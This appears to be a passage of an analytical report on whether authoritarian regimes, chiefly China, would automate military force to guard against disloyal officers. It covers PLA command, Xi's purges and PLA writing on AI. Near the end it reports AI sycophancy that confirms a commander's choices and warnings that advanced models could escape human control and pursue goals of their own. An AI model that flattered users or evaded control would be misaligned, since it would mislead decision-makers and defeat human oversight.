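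In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that machine loyalty is only simulated and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. But a ruler who orders troops to clear a square needs them to obey, and their feelings matter only because they affect obedience. Officers also simulate loyalty, sometimes for decades. The danger is that simulated loyalty will break down in conditions nobody tested. That danger is serious with an AI agent that plans operations and interprets vague orders, but much smaller with a drone that fires on a coded signal.

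Veitch also argues that if AI delivers the promised productivity gains, it will leave more people out of work and disaffected. A regime that adopts it may therefore face larger protests just as it comes to rely on systems it can't discipline. This argument doesn't depend on what machines feel, but it applies only if the regime automates the economy as well as the army.

These replies show that a ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would be exchanging one political risk for another, but they don't show that soldiers are safer for him. Many soldiers might refuse to shoot, which takes no special skill. Far fewer people could take over an armed drone fleet, but those who succeeded might control the whole force at once.

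### Three options with assumed numbers

A simple calculation, with numbers assumed for illustration, helps show what the choice depends on. Suppose a ruler faces a crisis in which he may need to use force, and losing power would do him 100 units of harm. He can rely on soldiers, on machines that fire only on a central order, or on machines that fire on their own.

Soldiers have a 5% chance of disobeying, which causes a loss of 100. Somebody has a 1% chance of seizing control of either kind of machine, which also causes a loss of 100. The communications link to the centrally commanded machines has a 30% chance of failing, but this causes a loss of only 5 because a machine without a link doesn't fire. The machines that fire on their own don't need a link, but they have a 2% chance of a malfunction that causes a loss of 100.

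| Option | Political risk | Technical risk | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5% × 100 = 5 | not counted | 5 |
| Machines that fire only on central order | 1% × 100 = 1 | 30% × 5 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Machines that fire alone | 1% × 100 = 1 | 2% × 100 = 2 | 3 |

On these numbers, the ruler would do best to replace his soldiers with machines but keep the decision to fire at the centre. The advantage over soldiers is not very robust. Soldiers would be the best option if the chance of disobedience were below 2.5%. They would also be better than centrally commanded machines if the chance of a seizure were above 3.5%, which is why the arguments about engineers and hackers matter so much.

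The risk of seizure is the same for both kinds of machine, so it cancels out when the ruler chooses between them. He should let the machines fire alone if

chance of a lost link × cost of a lost link > chance of a malfunction × cost of a malfunction

If a failed link counts as a loss of 5, machines that fire alone become the better choice once links fail more than 40% of the time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists planners' fear of jamming among the incentives for autonomy, and both sides in Ukraine have had to deal with jamming. Speed has a similar effect, because an order that arrives too late is as useless as one that never arrives. If missing the moment to fire counts as a loss of 10 instead of 5, the threshold falls from 40% to 20%, and machines that fire alone are already the better choice at the original failure rate of 30%.

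The result can reverse if a malfunction would do enough harm. Suppose the loss from a malfunction is 1,000, because the weapon might start a war with a nuclear-armed neighbour. Machines that fire alone then have an expected loss of 21, far more than soldiers. No amount of jamming would justify using them, because centrally commanded machines have an expected loss of only 6 even if their links always fail.

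Many malfunctions are much less serious for the ruler than the one assumed in the table. *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Africa* (2025) describes a computerised anti-aircraft cannon that began firing uncontrollably, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14 others. The accident posed no danger to the government. If the ruler's loss from a malfunction is 10, his loss from using machines that fire alone is 1.2, and he does better with them than with centrally commanded ones when links fail more than 4% of the time. A ruler who cares little about the deaths of his own soldiers or of bystanders will therefore automate sooner.

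The table also generously assumes that the people operating the centrally commanded machines always obey. A ruler can't steer a thousand drones himself. If there is more than a 0.5% chance that the operators refuse, again at a cost of 100, machines that fire without an operator become the lowest-cost option, even with no increase in jamming. So distrust of soldiers favours remote command only as long as a few reliable people can run the machines. If the regime needs thousands of operators, it again depends on many people who might refuse, and distrust starts to favour weapons that fire without an operator.

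The calculation leaves out the price of the weapons, how well each force fights and the fact that frightened soldiers also shoot the wrong people. It still separates two motives for automation that writers on autocracies often treat as one. A ruler who distrusts soldiers has a reason to remove them from the steps between the ruler's order and the target. Lost communications links and the need for speed are reasons to remove everyone, including the ruler, and they apply to democracies as well.

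### At home and at the front

The factors in the ruler's choice differ greatly between a crowd in the capital and a foreign army. Soldiers are more likely to refuse to shoot their own people, and Xu's explanation was that the lines are clear in battle, whereas people were mixed together in Beijing. Communications are usually better at home, where the regime controls the networks and protesters rarely have military jammers. Hasina's government imposed internet bans on the public, and a regime could do the same while keeping its own channels open. Crowds also move slowly enough for somebody at headquarters to watch the video and decide whether to use force.

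Identifying targets is harder at home. An image-recognition system can recognize a tank, but nothing visible distinguishes Xu's good people from his bad ones. Malinowski's imaginary drone avoids the problem by firing on any group of more than five. That rule would be easy to program, but the group might be a queue for bread or the families of the palace guard. A massacre that the ruler didn't order could bring far more people onto the streets and make the remaining soldiers change sides.

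Suppose that communication links at home fail only 5% of the time and that a malfunction there causes a loss of 1,000. The ruler's expected loss is then 1.25 with centrally commanded machines, 5 with soldiers and 21 with machines that fire alone. Regime security gives the ruler equally strong reasons to replace the soldiers and to keep a human at the centre making the decision to fire.

Against a foreign army, suppose that soldiers disobey only 1% of the time, that jamming breaks 60% of links and that a malfunction causes a loss of 10. The ruler's expected loss is now 1 with soldiers, 4 with centrally commanded machines and 1.2 with machines that fire alone. Machines that fire alone do much better than those that need a link, but they still have no political advantage over soldiers. If the ruler buys them, it will be for military reasons such as saving his soldiers' lives, hitting more targets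 or reacting faster. This changes if the war is so unpopular that troops desert or mutiny, or if the weapons could start a much larger war, where a malfunction might again cause a loss of 1,000.

An autonomous drone at the front is therefore poor evidence for Work's hypothesis, because a ruler who fully trusted his soldiers might buy it too. The weapons a regime uses against its own people are better evidence. Forethought suggests a strict rule that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave any human insurrection to the human army. A ruler who feared that army might also forbid weapons over the capital to fire by themselves. But he would want armed machines there, under the direct command of a few people he trusted, so that he did not have to depend on another General Xu.

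## How does the Communist Party control China's armed forces?

Every large PLA unit has both a commander and a political commissar, an officer who represents the Communist Party and ranks as the commander's equal. This may be one reason the 38th Group Army went into Beijing without General Xu. When Xu telephoned the order to his commissar and stood aside, the commissar already had authority over the same troops.

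The Chinese Communist Party designed its army, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to stay under Party control. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and must never let the gun command the Party. The PLA still belongs to the Party, not the Chinese state, and its recruits swear to follow the Party's leadership before they swear to obey orders. To guard against its army, the Party relies mainly on a second line of authority inside it, whereas Saddam Hussein and Hafez al-Asad each used a second army.

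### The commission, its chairman and the commissars

The Central Military Commission commands the PLA on the Party's behalf. The Party and the state formally have separate commissions, but the two normally have the same members. Since 2017 the commission has had seven seats, for a chairman, two vice chairmen and four other members. The four include the chief of the Joint Staff Department, which plans operations, and the director of the Political Work Department, which handles appointments and keeps officers' political files. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has been chairman since 2012.

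Under the Chairman Responsibility System, the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the final word on all military matters, and the other members can't outvote him. ISDP's *When Loyalty Becomes Liability* describes this system as the mechanism through which Xi personally commands the PLA. Phillip Saunders, in *PLA Autonomy and the Chinese Military Purges*, argues that Xi claimed this power but for years left the generals a good deal of room. Each part of the force received its share of promotions, and officers who waited their turn eventually got a chance at the top jobs. Scholars call the bargain behind this "conditional compliance", meaning that the army stayed politically loyal and the Party let it run military affairs. Xi also had a practical reason to accept the bargain, because running the country left him little time to command the army in detail. Saunders calls the general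 principle the First Saunders Theorem, which holds that "the scarcest resource in government is high-level attention".

Below the commission, the Party works inside the units. The commander directs training and operations, while the commissar handles political education, discipline and personnel. Both answer to the unit's Party committee, which votes on major decisions. Units as small as companies also have political officers. Discipline inspectors, military prosecutors and military courts give the leadership other ways to learn about its officers and punish them. Nearly all of these people belong to the PLA, so the military largely polices itself.

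The US Navy, by contrast, works on the principle of mission command, according to RAND's *Command and Control in U.S. Naval Competition with China* (2020). Leaders at every level know what their commander wants and have the authority to decide how to achieve it.

### One order, from Beijing to a target

Suppose that Xi decides to destroy the mobile air-defence launchers on Taiwan's west coast. Wuthnow, in *Who Does What?*, places command of a Taiwan war within the PLA's joint command structure, which begins with decision-makers at the national level. Outsiders know the levels of this structure better than they know who could overrule whom at each one, but in outline the order would travel like this:

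1. Xi decides on the attack. Other Party leaders would probably discuss it, but the military order is his to give.
2. The commission's Joint Staff Department and its joint operations command centre turn the decision into a plan, which names the forces, the targets and the time.
3. The Eastern Theater Command, the regional headquarters responsible for Taiwan, divides the work among its land, sea and air forces.
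4. A brigade receives its part. Its Party committee may meet to decide how to carry it out, if there is time, and then the commander gives the order with the commissar at his side.
5. A crew finds a launcher, checks that it is what the order describes, and fires.

At steps 3 and 4, the Party has at least two senior officers in the room who can report on each other, and at step 5 a soldier looks at the target.

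A drone swarm could replace the crews. The Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design III* (2026) describes Atlas, a system that the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group demonstrated in March 2026. One operator directed up to 96 fixed-wing drones, and the company claimed that they could tell targets apart, divide the work among themselves and strike. If Atlas works as claimed, a brigade could use it without changing the first four steps. Xi would still choose to attack, and the brigade would still order the launch. But the swarm would bypass step 5, because software would decide which trucks were missile launchers and which were civilian. Neither the commander nor the commissar would see that choice before the drone struck. The PLA may not use Atlas this way. According to the same article, some Chinese programmes reportedly keep a human in the loop for the final decision to attack.

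The Party would give up less control at step 5 than one might expect, because its committees never approved individual shots and its political officers watch people, of whom there would now be far fewer. But it could lose the ability to stop an attack. Suppose Xi accepts a ceasefire 20 minutes after the launch. Human crews can all receive an order to stop, although it takes time to pass down through all the levels and some crews might fire before it reaches them. A drone that has lost its link can't receive the order, so for the next few minutes Xi would be unable to call off an attack he had ordered.

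Software that gave advice at step 2 would instead bypass the staff officers and theatre commanders who turn the leader's wishes into plans. The recent purges have hit that part of the chain hardest.

### The purges

Xi has purged the officer corps twice. By March 2015, an official list from the first campaign included 31 current or former generals, most of them from the army and many in obscure regional posts. The second campaign began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Wuthnow's *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* analyses a Pentagon list of 43 officers purged by December 2025. At least 18 held posts at the level of a theatre commander or service head, and most of the 43 had made their careers in operations rather than political work. In October 2025 the leadership expelled nine officers together, including He Weidong, a vice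 chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Miao Hua, who had run its Political Work Department.

On 24 January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the other vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Observers had long seen Zhang as Xi's closest military ally, according to The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026). An editorial in PLA Daily, which China Daily (2026) reported in English, accused both men of "seriously trampling on and undermining" the Chairman Responsibility System. ISDP notes that this language was harsher than that used against earlier members of the commission.

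The formal steps took most of the year. The two generals lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August. On 21 September, Party leaders expelled them from the Party, subject to confirmation by its Central Committee, and their cases went to military prosecutors. According to the official statement in Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), they had formed cliques, been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes in return for promotions.

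Only two members of the commission remained, Xi and vice chairman Zhang Shengmin. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) describes Zhang Shengmin as a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argued in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the Central Committee, and saw two possible reasons why he had not. Xi might accept the damage to the army in exchange for political reliability, or he might regard the commission as ceremonial now that operational authority runs through him and his personal staff.

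The Central Committee met from 26 to 29 October and confirmed the expulsions. It also gave Zhang Shengmin a seat on the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, but ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported that he was still the only member of the commission besides Xi. Beijing had announced no new members by early December 2026. The lack of new appointments fits Lim's argument but does little to confirm it. According to an analysis cited in IANS's *Empty seats at China's plenum hint at how Xi will remake elite* (2026), the meeting was not called to make appointments, and Xi may be waiting to make them at the Party congress in the second half of 2027.

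Xi has begun to rebuild the levels below the commission. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that new full generals had taken over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts. In November, observers identified new theatre chiefs from their insignia and their seats at the October meeting, according to The Star's *China's new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Wuthnow wrote in February that the commission no longer worked as a source of military advice for Xi or as a high command that could plan and direct national operations. The new theatre chiefs may help at step 3, but they don't fix these problems with the commission at step 2.

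### What kind of distrust?

A ruler may distrust generals because they could overthrow him, or because they are corrupt, incompetent or dishonest about what their forces can do. These two kinds of distrust lead to different uses of machines, so it matters which one motivates the purges.

Wuthnow finds more evidence for the second. Some observers blamed a power struggle against a "Fujian clique" around He and Miao, but only four of the 43 officers on the Pentagon's list had served in the group army where that clique supposedly began. Before a speech by Xi in June 2024, 13 of the 15 officers purged came from the Rocket Force or the department that buys equipment. Afterwards, 21 of 25 came from elsewhere, and 16 of the 25 were operational commanders. Wuthnow concludes that the campaign started with corruption in missile forces and procurement, then widened as Xi tried to prepare the whole PLA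 to meet its 2027 goals. He accepts that fear of a powerful rival may explain Zhang Youxia's fall better than it explains the other purges. The Jamestown Foundation's *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* argues instead that Zhang fell because he disagreed with Xi about how to develop the military, and that this disagreement was also a political threat.

On this evidence, Xi looks more like a ruler who thinks his generals have failed him than one who expects a coup. But officers' careers can't show whether they were secretly plotting, and a leader who feared a coup might also start with officers who were easy to convict of bribery. Xi's motive matters for the argument from coup-proofing, which depends mainly on a leader's fear of being overthrown.

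The purges also removed many of the people who were supposed to watch the army, including leaders of the Political Work Department, the military courts and the commission for legal affairs. Wuthnow points out that only the discipline inspectors, who carried out the purge, escaped. Saunders considers four ways Xi could respond. He could promote younger generals with weaker networks, tighten the monitoring of officers, keep moving and purging senior commanders so that none becomes secure, or let the civilian security ministries watch the PLA. Saunders thinks the first is most likely, with modest improvements in monitoring, but doubts that any of the four will solve the problem. Constant purges might frighten generals into trying to remove Xi.

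### Replacing advice from officers

The party could also rely less on generals. In *China's AI Arsenal* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul of Georgetown University argue that China's leaders do not trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. AI decision-support systems could make up for the PLA's lack of combat experience by helping leaders understand an enemy and anticipate its moves. The PLA might therefore be tempted to use such systems as alternatives to its "weak, inexperienced officer corps". This idea is often called the substitution thesis.

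The three researchers examined thousands of PLA procurement requests from the previous three years. The requests are good evidence that the PLA wants decision-support software, but much weaker evidence of why. The US military is buying similar software for planning and targeting, as the article explains, and nobody infers that the Pentagon distrusts its officers. The purges support the claim about distrust more than the procurement requests do. The article also presents its thesis cautiously, as something the PLA "may be tempted" to do.

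Bresnick himself suggests, in an article for CEPA, a think tank in Washington, that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit what it can gain from such systems. If software can suggest a new target in 10 seconds but the brigade commander needs two hours to get permission to attack it, the software saves almost no time. But this problem mostly affects junior commanders. The leader at the top doesn't need permission, so centralisation may make the software more useful to the leadership in Beijing while making it less useful to a brigade.

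### What happens when officers lie to the software

Lim agrees that Xi may be betting on AI as a substitute for officers he distrusts, but gives two reasons to doubt that it will work. First, the PLA's own newspaper keeps insisting that human commanders are irreplaceable. Second, an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has a strong motive to report only what the leadership wants to hear. Software that relies on such reports will repeat their falsehoods, and may make them more convincing because they now come from a machine.

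Suppose that a landing on Taiwan requires 750 working amphibious vehicles and that ten brigades have 100 each. Every brigade reports that 90 are ready when only 60 are. Software that adds up the reports would count 900 and recommend going ahead, though only 600 work. A more sophisticated algorithm would not help if it had only the reports. An experienced general might do better, because he may remember exaggerating the same figures when he commanded a brigade.

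PLA units exaggerate their readiness. Lim notes that new disciplinary rules from late 2025 banned units from faking their preparations for war or inventing training results. Wuthnow cites a PLA Daily headline about an army brigade that used to wait for its alerts on Thursdays, presumably because they always came that day.

It is less clear that purges make the lying worse. He Weidong gave a speech in 2024 calling for a crackdown on fake combat capability, so the problem existed well before he was purged. Wuthnow suggests that inspectors may have found that He and his associates were themselves concealing poor readiness. Xi's campaign punishes false reports, which gives officers a reason to tell the truth, but it also punishes the failures they would have to report, which gives them a reason to lie. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether an officer thinks inspectors are more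 likely to catch the lie or to blame him for the problems he reports, such as broken vehicles. Lim's argument depends on officers fearing blame more than getting caught, which is plausible when they can't tell what brought their superiors down, but he has no direct evidence of it.

A leader could also use software to catch officers who file false reports. Lim worries about software that relies on what officers report, but software can also use data that equipment records automatically. If vehicles logged their fuel consumption and engine hours, for example, a program could flag those that had not moved for a month. Officers would soon learn to leave the engines running, but that would take fuel and effort, and many such records combined would be harder to fake than a form.

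Lim makes an exception for systems that learn mostly from sensors, such as those that recognise targets in images or track submarines. An officer's fear of losing his job doesn't change what a picture of an enemy destroyer shows. False reports therefore do the most harm to advice about whether to fight and whether the army is ready, and the least to the software a weapon uses to identify a ship.

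This distinction complicates the idea that authoritarian regimes have their own reasons to keep humans in control of lethal force, because it suggests that a regime whose officers lie can automate step 5 more safely than step 2. A leader who took Lim's advice would be sceptical of software that rated his army ready for war, but would have no new reason to distrust a drone that recognised launchers. He might trust the drone's camera more than the brigade commander's account of what the brigade had hit.

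### A stronger leader and weaker officers

The substitution thesis is about software that advises and leaves the decision to a human, but such software can still move the decision from one human to another. A theatre commander has influence partly because he knows things that Beijing doesn't, such as which of his units can really fight and what the enemy did this morning. If software gives Xi's staff the same information at the same time, they can question the commander's estimate, choose the targets themselves and send orders past him. This has a precedent in China's missile force, whose automated command network allows top leaders to skip levels in the chain of command, according to *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019).

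In the attack on Taiwan's launchers, steps 2 and 3 would then involve only a few people and a screen. Xi would have more control, at least on paper, while the theatre commander and his commissar would have less and would mostly pass on instructions. A human might still approve every attack, but he would be hundreds of miles away and would rely mainly on the software for what he knew about the target.

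Saunders's theorem about attention limits how far software could extend Xi's personal control. However good the software is, he would have to leave most targets to officers in the field or to the aides who run the system in Beijing. Those aides would then have a good deal of power, because leaders rarely ask about options they aren't shown. Xi already depends on such gatekeepers in the Central Military Commission's General Office, where Wuthnow sees signs of turmoil too.

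The other limit is that generals, besides supplying information, can tell a leader that his plan won't work. Lim reports that some analysts think Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli argued with Xi about the pace of modernisation, on the grounds that an army can't learn to fight jointly on a political timetable, though nobody outside knows whether they did. In principle, Xi could get such bad news more freely from a program than from a general, because a program has no career to protect, but the engineers who build it do, and they decide which assumptions count as realistic. If they adjust it until it stops producing unwelcome answers, Xi will have full authority over the decision to use force and nobody with the standing to tell him the numbers are wrong. Human control requires enough information for the decision to matter, and by that standard he would have less control than a chairman with six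 generals willing to argue.

Xi also has to rely on his officers' reports about weapons that choose their own targets. Even if a weapon's cameras identify a destroyer correctly, people decide which system to buy, run the trials and report the results. The 2023 purge that began with the Rocket Force soon reached the department that buys equipment, amid rumours of missiles filled with water. If Xi believes the officers who bought his missiles cheated him, he has good reason to question what their successors tell him about drones.

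## What do Chinese military writers say about trusting machines?

PLA officers, defence engineers and academics have published thousands of articles about AI in war. Many of the writers trust the technology less than Robert Work's hypothesis about authoritarian regimes would suggest. Their usual complaints are that it learns from bad data, may fail in battle and cannot be held responsible. They hardly ever write that it might endanger the Party.

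### The commander's final authority

The largest study of this writing is Lim's analysis of PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim used keywords to select about 57,000 articles on AI, command or Party control from more than 145,000 published between January 2018 and June 2026. He searched their full text for combinations of nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Lim didn't sort the articles by hand, so his counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain wording, not what each article argues.

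Articles affirming the commander's authority rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Lim treats this as growing insistence, but most of the rise reflects growing interest in AI. Articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, and the number linking AI to command roughly tripled. The share of AI articles affirming the commander's authority changed less, from about one in 21 to one in 16. So the editors' position has stayed mostly steady, and it didn't soften even though AI became far more capable in those years.

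This position allows machines considerable autonomy. PLA Daily's article of New Year's Eve 2024 favored a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", The Star reports, and executing a plan could include deciding which truck to hit. Lim finds that the newspaper's writers also describe commanders who delegate limited autonomy and keep the authority to intervene. A commander could therefore have the final say, in the newspaper's sense, over a drone swarm that picked its own targets, as long as he had ordered the launch and could recall the drones.

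### Where is the Party?

When PLA Daily's writers defend human command, Lim finds, operational arguments outnumber arguments about Party control by well over 20 to one. The writers discuss the commander, the battlefield and the chain of command, and they say a person must decide because only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. If the PLA itself held the regime-security thesis, PLA Daily would be a natural place to find it. The editors print arguments about Party control when the leadership wants them, as their editorial against Zhang Youxia showed, and a writer could safely argue that only a human should command because only a human can be loyal to the Party.

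This silence counts against the idea that the PLA openly justifies human control as a way of protecting the Party, because censors would have no reason to stop anyone from writing that. It counts less against the idea that the leadership wants human control for that reason, partly because some versions of the argument could never be printed. Nobody could warn in the commission's own newspaper that a colonel might turn 2,000 drones on the leadership, since that would admit that a colonel might want to. The silence is therefore no evidence about whether Xi fears such a coup.

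Lim also gives no baseline for the ratio. An article about command can hardly avoid words such as "commander" and "battlefield", whatever its author's motives, so we would need the same ratio for articles on another subject, such as artillery training, to know whether 20 to one is unusual. His main category could also miss relevant articles. An article saying that a brigade's Party committee, rather than software, must make the decision might not count as affirming the authority of a human commander.

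In *The PRC considers military AI ethics* (2022), Mark Metcalf of the University of Virginia describes PLA writing on military ethics as thoroughly political. PLA writers treat ethics as a matter for the Party to guide, and the slogan that sums up a soldier's duties begins with "Follow the Party!" Yet none of the handful of fairly authoritative PLA sources he examined on the ethics of military AI discussed the Party at all. Some of the writers were AI specialists and scientists, so they may have left the Party out simply because they write like engineers.

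Metcalf nevertheless concludes that the PLA's overriding problem is to benefit from autonomous weapons while giving the Party the absolute control it demands. He says that an operator who activates such a weapon hands control of it to the software, which current PLA doctrine does not accept. His conclusion comes very close to the regime-security thesis, but he infers it from how the Party runs the army in general. He cites no doctrinal text for the claim about operators, and he reports that the PLA has published no official policy on the ethics of military AI. He suggests that the writers may take the Party's role for granted. That is possible, but the same explanation would fit a subject on which the Party had no particular view.

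Lim warns against reading too much into his ratio, because professional responsibility and Party control are not separate in the PLA. An officer who writes that commanders are irreplaceable is also defending his profession's standing against algorithms or political interference. If that is why the articles appear, they show that officers have an interest in human control, but the thesis is about the regime's interest. A leader who distrusts his officers might not be persuaded by their arguments for their own importance.

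Holding commanders responsible could also serve the Party, because its discipline inspectors need an individual to blame. Wu and Qiao, two PLA Daily writers whom Metcalf translates, warned in 2020 that when a smart weapon makes a mistake, its designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors all share the blame. A rule that a commander always bears the responsibility would solve that problem for the inspectors, even if the rule's defenders never mentioned the Party. No writer in these studies spells this out, though, and a democratic army also wants someone to answer for a bombed hospital. The emphasis on responsibility is therefore compatible with the regime-security thesis but isn't evidence for it.

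### Software that may not work

Most of the doubts in Chinese military journals concern the quality of the technology. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for warfare in which AI is built into weapons, intelligence and command. It concentrates on the 59 articles, fewer than half, that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry wrote 16 and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Because Bresnick chose these 59 for their doubts, they can't show how common doubt was.

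The writers thought that the AI of the time could handle only narrow tasks with clear boundaries and could not distinguish combatants from non-combatants. They complained that nobody could explain its recommendations and that an enemy could tamper with its training data. China had not fought a war in over four decades, so the data came partly from exercises that were smaller and less intense than combat. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy added that some military data existed only on paper. Software trained on such flawed data could make lethal mistakes. For example, if Chinese vehicles always play the enemy in exercises, the software could learn to attack them.

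The Chinese experts Bresnick studied worried about hitting friendly forces, killing civilians, and starting or escalating wars. They also thought the PLA's standards and its testing of new systems were too weak to catch such problems in advance. Some were particularly concerned that people would lose control of AI systems in a crisis. Of the concerns in the journals, this one is closest to Elsa Kania's argument that the PLA will hesitate to trust unpredictable machines. But Bresnick points out that the US military appears to be struggling with several of the same problems, including trustworthiness and communications. The articles show that Chinese experts had reasons for caution, but not that those reasons were related to living under the Communist Party.

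The sample ends in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, so its writings also reflect an earlier stage of the technology. One of their complaints, about data, has become more common since then. Lim counts about 340 PLA Daily articles that link AI to the quality or management of data. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were 71 in the first half of 2026. Some of these articles warn that skewed training data could lead a model to waste fire on secondary targets, or that a system could score well in tests and do badly in battle.

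Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, asked whether officers who know about such problems still expect too much of AI. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he surveyed every article on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023, about 370 in all. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI. Forty discussed its use in decision-making and 27 discussed unmanned weapons. He found that the writers knew the dangers well. They warned that weapons could escape their operators' control or strike first by accident, and that operations could move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis.

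The writers were still optimistic, and some expected AI to take over command in three phases. First it would improve human decisions, for instance by finding similar past wars for a commander to study. Then it would draft whole operational plans, and finally it would dominate battlefield decisions from planning to combat. They noted that AI had already outscored 90% of candidates in the US bar exam and suggested it might likewise surpass most commanders. Some thought that in time only AI could defeat an enemy's AI, which would make human command a handicap.

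One argument in PLA Daily explains how the writers could accept AI's dangers and still keep their hopes for it. London in the early 20th century had 300,000 horses and a serious manure problem, which disappeared when cars replaced the horses. According to the argument, new forms of war may likewise make many of the old problems irrelevant. Takagi concludes that the PLA understands the risks and is betting on AI anyway. He adds that such hopes are not unique to China, since Work said in 2017 that AI might change the nature of warfare.

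This optimism matters because many of the reasons for human control are temporary. An officer who keeps a human in the loop because image recognition is poor will need another reason once it becomes good. Some of the writers Takagi cites treated human control as temporary, holding that humans would remain supreme "until the technological singularity arrives", when AI overtakes human intelligence. A regime that wanted human control for its own safety would have a more durable reason, because better image recognition does nothing to prevent a coup. The argument from responsibility would also last, and it may be why PLA Daily's position did not change as the technology improved.

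More recently, Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, PLA Daily warned of a "severe threat" from AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is plainly wrong. The PLA Daily article attributed sycophancy to training models on human feedback, and warned that it could confirm choices a commander had already made. This weakens the hope that software would give a leader bad news more freely than a general does, because a model with no career to protect can still learn to flatter if people prefer agreeable answers.

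### Who plans and who fires

PLA writers largely agree that humans should command, but they disagree about whether a human has to fire the weapon. Metcalf summarises two opposing views that PLA Daily printed in March 2021. Liang expected unmanned systems to eventually do nearly all the fighting, with few human casualties. Hong replied that humans must keep the "right to fire", citing the law of war and the civilians US drones had killed. Metcalf reads the debate as a sign that the PLA, and by extension the Party, was still undecided. That seems right, since an official newspaper has little reason to print both sides of a question that its owners have settled.

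In *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, Chen reports that engineers at the PLA's National Defence University built a "virtual commander" and tested it in a laboratory in Hebei province. It imitates a human commander's experience, personality and even flaws, and holds supreme command in large computer war games that involve every branch of the PLA. Chen explains that it has no authority outside the laboratory because China forbids AI to lead the armed forces and, under the principle that the Party commands the gun, only the Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA.

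That is an unusually direct link between Party control and keeping AI out of command. But it comes from Chen, a reporter for the Hong Kong newspaper the South China Morning Post, who does not attribute it to the engineers. The confinement also proves little, because no sensible military would put an experimental program in charge of real forces. Chen's description of the rest of the PLA is more revealing. Drones and robotic dogs near the enemy are getting more freedom to move and fire, while humans keep command at headquarters. If that is accurate, the principle that the Party commands the gun keeps humans in control of the decision to go to war and the general plan, but has little effect on who chooses individual targets.

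Rong and Hu (2025), both at the same university's College of Joint Operations, state the dilemma over firing most clearly in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, published in PLA Daily. Hu Xiaofeng, who has held the rank of major general, was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They ask whether armed forces could give artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, the authority to fire weapons. They write that without this authority such weapons will deter an enemy much less, but with it human lives will depend on machines that have no stake in them.

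Rong and Hu don't resolve the dilemma. They write that AI must stay under human control because people might misuse it in moments of passion or impulse, but they also doubt that humans could supervise something more intelligent than themselves. They advise the PLA to embrace AGI boldly and also to be cautious. The full English translation never mentions the Party. Hu's rank and experience suggest that senior people in the PLA took the problem seriously in January 2025, but the essay's translator found no visible follow-up. According to the translator, PLA writers turned to more practical questions over the next two years, such as how to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

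Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies reports in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025) that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command as the next step, though a distant one. She lists political risk among the main obstacles, along with bias, unreliable systems and a shortage of good data and skilled people. But she also thinks continued corruption among senior officers could lead the PLA leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a way around potential disloyalty. On her account, worries about political control could either slow or speed up the adoption of AI in command, depending on whether the leadership distrusts the software or its senior officers more.

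### Machines with goals of their own

In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, gave a much more dramatic reason for keeping AI under human control. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan (2026), warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. The warning appeared again on the journal's website 11 days later, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?").

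The coup-proofing argument faced the objection that a targeting program has no ambition to seize power. But if a ruler believed that an AI system could develop unwanted goals of its own, he would have the same reason to restrict it as to restrict a general, and perhaps a stronger one, since the Party knows how to watch and purge a general. This reason would apply mainly to advanced models that draft plans or give orders, and hardly at all to a drone's target-recognition software.

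The essay doesn't make this argument, however. Qing Yuan writes about a danger to humanity and doesn't mention the army's loyalty. The passage on military AI makes the familiar points that autonomous weapons are spreading, that AI in command leaves less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's misjudgment could quickly escalate a conflict. Qing Yuan calls for AI to remain under human control at all times, but proposes that governments start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, and that industry keep reasonable room to experiment.

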